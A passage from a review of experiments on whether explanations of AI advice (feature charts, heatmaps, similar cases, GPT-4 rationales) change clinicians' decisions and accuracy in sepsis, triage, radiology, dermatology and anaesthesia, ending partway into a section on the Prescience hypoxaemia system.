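The shifts are also absolute, so doses 50 ml/h above and 50 ml/h below baseline both count as 50. They measure how much prescribing changed, but not whether it moved towards the advice. Some shift would appear even if the extra information had no effect, because two groups of doctors rarely choose identical doses. The peer condition's shift of 70 ml/h was statistically indistinguishable from no effect, which suggests that this background variation is large.

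Doctors took an average of 79 seconds per case with the plain suggestion and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they studied the five features at all, they did so quickly.

Advice also changed how much the doctors disagreed. Their prescriptions varied more when the recommended dose was higher than unaided doctors would have given, and less when it was lower. This happened with peer information and with AI advice, whether or not the AI advice was explained. It may be because doses can't go below zero, which leaves doctors less room to differ when they lower a dose than when they raise it.

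Nagendran and colleagues also asked the doctors how useful the explanations were. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated them 2.22 on average and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors' doses matched the explained suggestions. The doctors' attitudes to AI, measured beforehand, didn't predict adherence either. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to judge explanations.

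The main weakness of the experiment is that the cases had no agreed correct dose, so nobody can say whether a shift of 90 ml/h helped or harmed the patients. The doctors also saw each patient at a single moment, whereas on a ward they would give some fluid, watch the blood pressure and adjust the dose.

### Survival estimates under time pressure

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, used a task with more time pressure. Thirty-two anaesthetists and intensive-care physicians in Vienna, 21 of them in training, reviewed the paper records of 59 critically ill patients on ordinary wards. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and then estimated it again. Finally, they chose between intensive and palliative care, assuming that the pandemic had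 made beds scarce. They had four hours for all 59 patients and typically took three.

Laxar and colleagues randomised whether the advice for each patient came with an explanation. They had expected explanations to increase the weight of advice, which is how far a physician's judgement moved toward the advice, as a share of the initial gap between the two. The median was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (p = 0.115).

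In 30% of cases the weight was zero, and the median of the rest was 0.5. The physicians therefore seem to have either kept their first estimate or moved roughly halfway toward the computer's, so the overall median of 0.33 describes neither response well. Some of the zeros could also come from physicians who moved away from the advice, since Laxar and colleagues limited the weight to values between 0 and 1.

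The typical change in estimated survival was only 4 percentage points, but that could matter for a borderline patient. Each additional point of estimated survival was associated with about 16% higher odds of admission to intensive care. If that relationship is causal, 4 extra points would raise a patient's chance of admission from 50% to about 64%.

The physicians believed they were using two independent AI systems, one of which gave explanations. Both actually showed the same survival figure, which came from a formula based on the 4C score, a points score for patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19. The explanation was a chart that ranked real and fictional factors, using values the researchers had generated entirely at random.

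The study's main weakness as evidence about explanations is that it tests the effect of a plausible-looking chart, not a faithful one. Some physicians questioned the factors in the chart, which may have offset any reassurance it gave the others. Still, the results show no sign that a meaningless chart makes physicians follow advice more closely.

Trust changed more than behaviour did. The researchers later asked the physicians to recall how much they had trusted each system, and the median was 7 out of 10 for the one with explanations and 4 for the one without (p = 0.007). However, they asked in February 2023, about eight to fourteen months after the sessions, and only some of the physicians remembered.

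The results of a questionnaire at the end of each session seem to conflict with the sepsis experiment. Physicians who said the software had influenced them more had in fact given it more weight (the correlation was 0.81), and those who trusted it more also shifted their judgements further (0.56). The results may differ because Laxar and colleagues asked about the software as a whole, while Nagendran and colleagues asked how useful the explanations were. People may know roughly how far they followed a computer without knowing whether its explanation influenced them.

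### Estimating the risk of a heart attack

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found a large effect in a much smaller experiment. They recruited healthcare workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 28 of them, of whom 20 were nurses and only five were doctors. Each person estimated a patient's chance of soon having a heart attack, saw the model's suggestion and estimated again. They did this for one patient with the suggestion alone and for a similar patient with an explanation as well, in random order.

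The model was Doctor AI, a recurrent neural network that predicts future diagnoses from the sequence of a patient's past visits. The explanation highlighted in blue the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction. Yellow dots marked diagnoses that were absent from the record but would have changed the prediction, and a short written summary appeared underneath.

The median weight of advice was 0 for the suggestion alone and 0.31 with the explanation (p = 0.002). In other words, more than half the participants didn't change their estimate after seeing the suggestion alone. Participants' confidence in their answers, stated trust and intention to use the system did not differ significantly between the two versions.

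Participants had asked for explanations, but many were dissatisfied with the one they received. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found it slow to interpret because there was too much on the screen. Panigutti and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, as a reason the explanation may have influenced people despite its perceived poor quality.

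With only two patients per participant, a few unusual answers could have a large effect on the result. The advice was also always 100%, because the model predicted only whether a heart attack would happen and the researchers selected patients for whom it correctly predicted one. A nurse who already put the risk at 80% would have to claim certainty to follow the advice fully. One participant wanted the system to give a numerical risk, since the study had asked participants for one.

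The measure is also flawed because its published formula uses absolute differences, which ignore the direction of the change. Moving away from the advice therefore counts as taking it. If the advice was 100%, a nurse who went from 60% to 80% would have a weight of 0.5, and so would a nurse who went from 60% to 40%.

### Blood orders before surgery

The participants in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing a decision support system's results, which were shown alone, with SHAP, or with a clinical explanation. Each condition had six vignettes, and the design was counterbalanced to spread the effects of practice and fatigue across the conditions.

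Clinicians accepted the advice more with the clinical explanation than with results alone or results with SHAP. Acceptance also correlated with their scores for trust, satisfaction and usability.

The abstract doesn't report how large the differences were or whether SHAP increased acceptance compared with results alone. It also doesn't identify the model behind the recommendations, which could have been a boosted ensemble, a type of model often explained with SHAP. The experiment is evidence that two explanations can affect the same kind of decision differently, but not that SHAP had no effect or that clinicians made better decisions with the clinical explanation.

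### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Model | Explanation | Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Five features closest to the group average | Shift in fluid dose | 90 ml/h | 85 ml/h |
| Laxar and colleagues | Points score, presented as AI | Chart with random values | Median weight of advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
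| Panigutti and colleagues | Recurrent neural network | Highlighted diagnoses and a written summary | Median weight of advice | 0 | 0.31 |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Not named in the abstract | SHAP or a clinical explanation | Acceptance | Lower than with the clinical explanation | Higher with the clinical explanation than with SHAP |

**Ceiling effects.** Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the suggestion alone may already have moved most doctors as far as they were willing to go, leaving little for an explanation to add. The heart attack study fits this idea, because the suggestion alone had almost no influence there, which left the explanation much more room to help. Laxar and colleagues note that people in advice experiments typically move about 30% of the way towards the advice. The explanation in the heart attack study may only have raised the influence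 of an unusually unconvincing suggestion to about that level.

But a median weight of 0.35 is far from the maximum of 1, so any ceiling in the Vienna study was a limit on the physicians' willingness, not on the scale. A ceiling is also hard to reconcile with the blood-ordering experiment, where the clinical explanation raised acceptance above the level with SHAP, so clinicians in the SHAP condition can't have reached their limit.

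The four explanations took very different forms. A list of typical features, a chart of random numbers and a highlighted medical history would probably have different effects even if the underlying models were identical. The two explanations that did not change clinicians' judgements were also the two whose content clinicians openly questioned. Implausible content may be why they had no effect, but the evidence is only suggestive, because participants in the heart attack study also complained about their explanation and still changed their judgements.

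The charts may also have given the doctors the wrong kind of information. A doctor choosing a fluid dose needs to know why more fluid would help this patient, which even correct attributions don't show.

An explanation may persuade a doctor because it adds a clinical argument for the recommendation. Suppose a system recommends ordering two units of blood, with the explanation that the patient is anaemic and the operation often causes heavy bleeding. A surgeon might order the blood for those reasons even if the model had used neither of them. Higher acceptance would then show that the argument was good, but not that the surgeon understood the model. A language model could write such an explanation whether or not it matched the attributions, as Pratama and Tseng's audit of loan explanations showed.

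Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some clinicians the same clinical text without the model's recommendation. The peer condition in the sepsis experiment is the closest to this control because it gave doctors relevant clinical information without any AI. It did not have a significant effect, but a plot of other doctors' doses is much less of an argument than a written reason.

The order of presentation is unlikely to have caused the conflict, because all four experiments varied or counterbalanced it. Laxar and colleagues also tested whether including an explanation with a physician's first piece of advice affected the later cases, and found no effect (p = 0.815). A contrast effect is still possible in the heart attack study. Participants who saw the explained version first may have found the unexplained suggestion thin by comparison and ignored it. Random order spreads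 this effect across the group but doesn't remove it, and with one patient per version it could account for part of the difference.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists behavioural measures such as weight of advice, changed decisions, adherence and the average gap between the AI's decision and the person's. These measures can produce different results from the same data. Suppose doctors would give 100 ml/h unaided and the model suggests 200 ml/h. If an explanation leads half of them to give 150 ml/h and the other half to give 50 ml/h, the average absolute shift is 50 ml/h, but the average weight of advice is 0.

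The same weight can produce a larger or smaller change in an estimate, depending on how far the advice is from the first estimate. If the advice is 100%, someone who starts at 40% and has a weight of 0.31 moves up by about 19 percentage points. In Vienna, where the advice was usually much closer to the first estimate, a median weight of 0.33 meant a change of only 4 points.

The heart attack experiment also collected far less data, with two pairs of estimates from each of 28 people, compared with 1,888 pairs from 32 people in the Vienna experiment. Small studies are more likely to produce large effects by chance, so the null result from Vienna deserves more weight than the positive heart attack result, even though the Vienna explanation was fake. Neither result shows how experienced doctors would respond to a faithful and readable SHAP chart for a boosted model.

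### Moving towards advice and deciding better

Following advice more closely helps only when the advice is good. In the heart attack study, every upward revision was an improvement because the researchers had chosen only correct predictions. The same persuasive effect would be harmful if the prediction were wrong. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, found that explanations reduced medical students' accuracy when the AI was wrong.

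A newer sepsis experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), measured both whether physicians' treatment decisions shifted and how good those decisions were. In it, 228 US critical care physicians each worked through four to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they chose one of 14 to 16 treatment plans, which combined a decision about fluid with one about vasopressors. Five experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if the physician picked a plan with the panel's highest rating.

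The model was a deep neural network, not an ensemble. It found the 100 most similar past cases and compared the death rates of patients who had received each treatment. The physicians saw no feature attributions. Each physician was randomly assigned to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. All of them also decided one case without AI.

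Unaided physicians chose an optimal plan 47.1% of the time. The table shows what happened when the AI suggested something to do:

| Advice | Chose a plan the AI suggested: unaided | Chose a plan the AI suggested: with advice | Optimal decisions with advice | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 8.0% | 26.8% | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 15.6% | 38.5% | 47.9% | 31.2% |

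Showing physicians options to consider raised the share who chose a suggested plan by about 23 percentage points, but the share of optimal decisions was almost the same as without AI. Measuring only movement towards the advice would have made this format look successful.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than physicians did unaided, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). They did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, who made optimal decisions 42.9% of the time. They also did far better than they would have by following every recommendation.

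One reason may be that physicians adapted the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues call a plan adjacent if it matches the recommendation on fluid or vasopressors and differs by one step on the other. For example, a physician might accept the suggested fluid but add a vasopressor. When the recommendation was good, physicians with AI chose adjacent plans less often than unaided physicians (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they seemed to choose adjacent plans more often (38.8% against 25.5%), although this increase alone could be due to chance.

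With poor advice, adjacent plans were also optimal much more often than plans further away. Adapting the advice may not have caused the better decisions, because the physicians chose whether to adapt it, and better physicians may have been more likely to do so. The result still shows a problem with counting advice only as accepted or rejected, since a physician who improves a poor recommendation by changing half of it would count as having rejected it.

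In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed similar behaviour among 24 intensive-care clinicians making decisions about real sepsis cases with an AI system. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the system, but they often followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another, which the researchers call negotiation.

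*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment with the three conditions needed to isolate an explanation's effect on decision quality: no AI, the AI's suggested insulin dose, and the suggested dose with an explanation. Eight clinicians chose doses using the records of 40 patients, and the researchers compared these with an expert panel's doses. The model was again a deep-learning system. The improvement in accuracy was slight and not statistically significant, but an experiment with only eight clinicians could easily miss a useful benefit.

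Agreement with a prediction doesn't always lead to the matching action either. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 telehealth providers to diagnose strep throat from symptoms and a photograph. The providers first judged four cases with the Centor score, a simple clinical checklist, and then four with a mock-up of an AI system. The researchers had set the AI's answers by hand, and all were correct. Every provider also saw performance figures, feature contributions or similar cases in support of the AI's answer.

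The providers were more accurate with the AI than with the checklist, and they agreed with the AI more often. Since nobody saw the AI's answer alone, the study can't show how much of this came from the supporting information, and because the order was fixed, practice could have helped too. Yet the providers reported less trust in the AI than in the checklist and referred more patients for an in-person test to confirm the result.

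## Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

The AI in the strep throat study was never wrong, so the study couldn't show whether explanations help clinicians reject a model's mistakes. Other experiments include some wrong advice.

### Choosing an antidepressant

In the experiment of this kind closest to feature attribution, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. Each clinician saw 17 vignettes in random order, five without advice and 12 with a recommended drug. The recommendation was correct in eight of the 12 and incorrect in four.

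There was no model behind the advice. The researchers made up the recommendations and told participants that each came from a different model, so that nobody could form a view of how accurate "the AI" was. They used four kinds of explanation:

- None: the recommendation alone.
- Placebo: a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes.
- Feature-based: four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
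- Heuristic-based: prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

The feature-based version resembles the top few bars of a SHAP chart, although no software computed it.

Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the most common rating for the drug they chose. The wrong recommendations were all drugs that scored 0, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. Their scores with advice were:

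| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Incorrect recommendations significantly lowered the average score, to 0.299. Correct ones raised it only to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. Across all the scenarios with advice, clinicians scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without it. They would have scored 0.667 by always choosing the recommended drug.

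Clinicians scored significantly below the unaided level only when a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation (p = 0.004). Isolating the effect of the explanation requires comparing that score (0.262) with the score for a wrong recommendation without an explanation (0.298), and Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between the two. The lists of features clearly didn't protect clinicians from bad advice, but the evidence that they did additional harm is weak.

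Clinicians also seemed largely unaware of the problem. Their confidence in their choices was about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent, although they rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones.

Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians were also less accurate, possibly because they rejected advice that was right two-thirds of the time.

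The experiment may understate the harm from a real model's mistakes. Each screen also listed four other drugs that the experts considered reasonable, and these stayed the same when the top recommendation was wrong. A clinician who rejected the bad suggestion still had good alternatives in view, whereas a real model's whole list might be wrong. The scoring is also debatable, because clinicians working alone averaged less than a "fair" rating, which suggests that many disagreed with the panel about good prescribing.

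### When more agreement raises accuracy

An explanation can make clinicians more accurate without helping them recognise the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If clinicians accept 85% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they are correct for 68 of the 80 patients the model gets right and 12 of the 20 it gets wrong, or 80 in total.

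An explanation that was merely persuasive might raise agreement by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, to 95% and 50% respectively. The clinicians would then be correct on 86 patients, accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 10 wrong ones. They would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates would still be 45 points. They would gain because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

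In symbols, accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

where $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are right, $a$ is the share of right answers that clinicians accept, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers they accept. Raising $a$ and $b$ by the same amount $d$ changes accuracy by $(2p-1)\,d$. The result is positive if the model is right more than half the time and negative if it is right less than half the time:

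| Patients the model gets right | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| 50 of 100 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 0 |
| 40 of 100 | 70 | 68 | −2 |

The 50% threshold applies only when the decision is yes-or-no and the explanation increases agreement equally whether the model is right or wrong. With 24 antidepressants to choose from, a clinician who accepts a wrong recommendation does no worse if they would otherwise have chosen another bad drug. More generally, if an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by $g$ points when the model is right and lowers it by $l$ points when the model is wrong, it helps overall when the model's accuracy exceeds $l/(g+l)$.

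A higher total is therefore poor evidence of appropriate reliance. The researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong, and a different choice could have reversed the result.

### From patient records to medical images

Most experiments with incorrect advice use medical images, and the explanations shown in them are quite unlike SHAP charts. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. A prototype or similar-case display shows other images that the model treats as comparable. A written rationale is an argument in words.

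These differences affect what a clinician can check. A radiologist can look at the area under a heatmap and decide whether there is a tumour, but a clinician who reads that lactate added 15 percentage points to the predicted risk knows the lactate level and cannot verify the 15. Image explanations are probably easier to check, so a benefit found in radiology may not carry over to risk charts.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

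In the three-stage ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and one obstetrician in training estimated fetal age from 65 images per stage. The model was a neural network that explained its predictions with similar image parts.

| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
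| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The predictions reduced the error significantly (p = 0.008). None of the changes in the last column was significant (p = 0.6 for the error). Because the order of the stages was fixed, practice could account for the last 1.4 days of improvement or hide some harm caused by the explanations.

Participants also differed widely, which the averages do not show. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than with predictions alone. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

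Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (the correlation between the rating and the change in error was −0.74). In the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, ratings of usefulness were not linked to behaviour. The ultrasound participants may have had a better sense of whether they were being helped, but a correlation from ten people is weak evidence.

The model's mean error was only 9.4 days, so anyone who copied it every time would have beaten the group's average at every stage. With explanations, participants ignored a better prediction about twice as often as they followed a worse one. An explanation that merely persuaded them to agree with the model more often would therefore probably have reduced their error. The task may also have encouraged deference, because sonographers don't normally estimate age by eye.

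Seeing the explanations raised participants' confidence slightly but not their trust in the model. Over the whole study, their willingness to use machine learning for this task in practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5.

### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 220 physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The advice was right for three-quarters of the cases. A local explanation was a box drawn around the suspicious area, and a global one was a similar image from a previous case.

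| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right. The 2.5-point difference when the advice was wrong could be due to chance. If both differences are real, boxes lead to higher overall accuracy than comparison images as long as the AI is right more than 25% of the time, which any usable system would be.

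But with either explanation, physicians got only about a quarter of the cases right when the advice was wrong. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the boxes or the images helped or hurt compared with a bare prediction. Physicians also agreed with the AI's diagnosis more quickly when they saw boxes, whether or not the diagnosis was right. The release quotes Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warning against relying too much on the computer.

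Unexpectedly, when the advice was right, non-radiologist physicians did better with boxes only if the AI displayed high confidence, whereas radiologists did better with them only if it displayed low confidence. Developers therefore can't assume that a display tuned on one group will suit the other.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared explained with unexplained predictions. Radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without disease, was higher with explained predictions (83.8%) than with unexplained ones (79.1%; p = 0.010).

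Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement must have come from the healthy X-rays. Judging by the figures, radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of these without explanations and 77% with them. This is good evidence that explanations can help specialists avoid false alarms, but less direct evidence that they help specialists catch a model's mistakes, since these averages don't separate the X-rays the AI got right from those it got wrong.

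### Explanations that reveal a biased model

Explanations should be most valuable when a model relies on something irrelevant, because they can expose the fault, as LIME did for Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier. In a randomised vignette study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice this kind of fault in systematically biased models.

According to the University of Michigan, the explanations clearly showed that the AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The biased models seriously reduced clinicians' performance, and the explanations did not help them recover.

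The result is discouraging because the explanations were accurate about the models' faults. Jabbour thinks developers need better ways to communicate the reasons for a model's output to clinicians. Clinicians may not have understood the displays, or may have seen the irrelevant cue as reasonable. Low bone density, for instance, can suggest frailty, and frail patients often do worse. A SHAP chart has the same limitation, since its bars show how much each feature contributed but not whether it should have.

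Overall accuracy can also mislead when a model is biased. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 80 and 30% of older patients, and a fifth of all patients are in the older group. If an explanation raises clinicians' agreement with the model by 10 points, whether the advice is right or wrong, it raises their accuracy by 8 points for younger patients and lowers it by 4 for older ones. Overall accuracy still rises by 5.6 points, so a study that reported only the total would support using the explanation despite the lower accuracy for older patients.

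### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. One of these groups got a single answer, another got five ranked possibilities with short justifications, and the third got one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each from a brief description and at least one scan.

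Radiologists with the step-by-step version were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single answer (p = 0.040). The single answer improved accuracy by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of the cases when it was asked to reason step by step and in 75% when it was asked for a single answer, so some of the 7.2 points probably came from better advice, not from the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the step-by-step group still had a significant advantage (p = 0.016). They found no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this restriction also removes cases in which the format could have made the most difference.

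They conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors in the model's diagnosis. The table shows how often radiologists' answers matched the model's, with ranges where the rate depended on whether the explanation itself was correct:

| Format | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked possibilities (top one) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
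| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The conclusion holds only in comparison with the ranked list, which led radiologists to accept far more wrong diagnoses than the step-by-step reasoning did. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the single answer alone. Compared with the single answer, the reasoning seems to have helped mainly by leading them to accept more correct diagnoses.

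They also don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, 94% of their answers still matched the model's, slightly more than when the reasoning was correct. They may have found the diagnosis plausible and paid little attention to the argument for it.

Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent how the model reached its decision. In this respect, it is a weaker kind of explanation than an attribution.

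### Lay people and doctors judging skin conditions

A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gave similar tools to people with and without medical training. The figures here come from the December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

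In the lay experiment, 623 people judged whether moles in 12 photographs were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. The AI was a neural network, and the researchers selected the photographs so that it was right about ten of every participant's 12. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% unaided to 75.8% with AI. Participants saw one of four displays, the last of which used text by a version of GPT-4 that accepts images:

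| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. With the written explanation, participants gained 13.4 when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong, for an overall gain of 7.7. Each error hurt more than each right answer helped, but the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes the same point in Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

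Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. By the formula above, the explanation would do more harm than good if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. The same calculation for Jacobs and colleagues' feature lists, compared with no explanation, gives a threshold of 92%, but both differences used in it could easily be due to chance. Both thresholds also depend on people following a less accurate model just as readily, which is likely only if they can't tell that it is less accurate.

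Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the displays, but the additional harm from written explanations of wrong predictions was significant (p = 0.035). Participants also tended to believe written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. One explanation applied the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry, to an unusual but harmless mole, and a lay reader would find it hard to dispute.

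The experiment with 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which mostly showed four conditions but had 30 others mixed in. The AI, a different neural network, was right about 79% of the time. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was correct for only 11.5% of photographs, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions made almost no difference to their accuracy with any of the displays.

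Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience that comes from expertise, but it may instead reflect the doctors' low starting accuracy. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway can't lose accuracy by accepting a wrong suggestion. The measure of deference is also flawed, because it counts participants as deferential if they got every case wrong when the AI was wrong, even if they rejected the AI's diagnoses and gave different wrong ones.

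Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. They relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether its advice was right or wrong. Knowledge probably offers some protection against incorrect advice, but an experiment in which doctors usually start with the right answer would test this much better.

The doctors' first-choice accuracy rose least with written explanations, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction and its confidence. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the preprint gives p = 0.268 for this difference, so it could be due to chance.

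When people see the advice may also matter. In half the conditions, participants saw it before making their own diagnosis. Final accuracy was about the same either way, but with written explanations, the share of doctors classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's advice came first. Xu tells Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind. If so, doctors who see a risk score as soon as they open a record could be less likely to catch them. The published abstract, which Stanford University lists, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stick to the first suggestion.

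### Whether explanations help non-specialists

One could argue that these mixed results understate the benefit to clinicians working outside their specialty. A radiologist may not need a box around a pneumonia, but an emergency doctor reading an X-ray at night may not know where to look.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence for this. In the study, 222 physicians reviewed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which came with or without marks on the image. The marks raised accuracy by 5.66% among internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41% among radiologists (p = 0.120). With marks, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

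The effect of the marks was just significant for non-specialists and not significant for radiologists, but the two effects are only about two points apart. These results don't show that marks help non-specialists and do nothing for radiologists.

A bigger limitation is that all the advice in the experiment was correct. In the formula above, $p$ was 1, so anything that increased agreement also increased accuracy. Gaube and colleagues show that non-specialists can use a correct explanation, but not that they could spot an incorrect one. The mole experiment suggests that people with no medical training can't spot one. Khanna and colleagues found that explanations made medical students less accurate when the AI was wrong, which suggests that some training isn't enough either.

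The people with the most to gain from a model's advice may also be the most easily misled by it. Among the lay participants, those classed as deferential judged 65.8% of moles correctly before seeing any advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest. It makes sense for them to follow a model that is right 83% of the time, even if they don't understand it. An explanation that encourages them to do so would help on average, provided somebody else is likely to catch the model's mistakes.

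Average accuracy can be the wrong goal because it gives a missed melanoma and a needless referral equal weight. Most of the lay participants' improvement came from recognising harmless moles. That could spare people some worry and appointments, but finding more cancers would matter far more.

It is also uncertain whether non-specialists would benefit from feature charts as they do from marks on an image. In the telehealth study by Gomez and colleagues, providers trusted the AI less on average when it displayed feature contributions (a rating of 4.62) than they trusted the simple checklist (4.95). Their rating of the AI when it displayed similar cases (4.82) did not differ significantly from the checklist's. The three AI displays also did not differ significantly from one another, so this only weakly suggests that clinicians find feature contributions less convincing than examples.

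## Simulated wards and live hospital use

Hardly any of the clinicians in these experiments saw Shapley values computed from a working ensemble, but the anaesthetists who tested Prescience did. Prescience is a boosted model that warns of hypoxaemia, a drop in blood oxygen, during surgery under general anaesthesia.

### Warnings of low blood oxygen

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built from the records of about 53,000 operations at two hospitals. One version, with 4,000 trees, estimates before surgery whether hypoxaemia will occur at any point during the operation. Another, with 1,242 trees, predicts whether it will occur in the next five minutes, using 3,905 features from the monitors, the ventilator, drug records and the patient's history.

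The display compares the current odds of hypoxaemia with the typical odds. It shows features that raise the risk in purple and those that lower it in green. In the paper's example, the odds are 2.4 times the typical level. A high body mass index multiplies them by 1.9, a low tidal volume (shallow breaths) by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and all other factors by 1.2. These multipliers, which apply to odds rather than risk, are Shapley values in a more readable form, because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds.

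Prescience predates TreeSHAP, so its software sampled groups of features and filled in the unknown ones from 20 typical records. This took less than five seconds. The software also combined the features derived from one signal, such as several running averages of blood oxygen, into a single bar.

Five practising anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations on a web page and estimated each patient's risk with a slider. They had Prescience's help for about half the tasks, and nobody judged the same case twice. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

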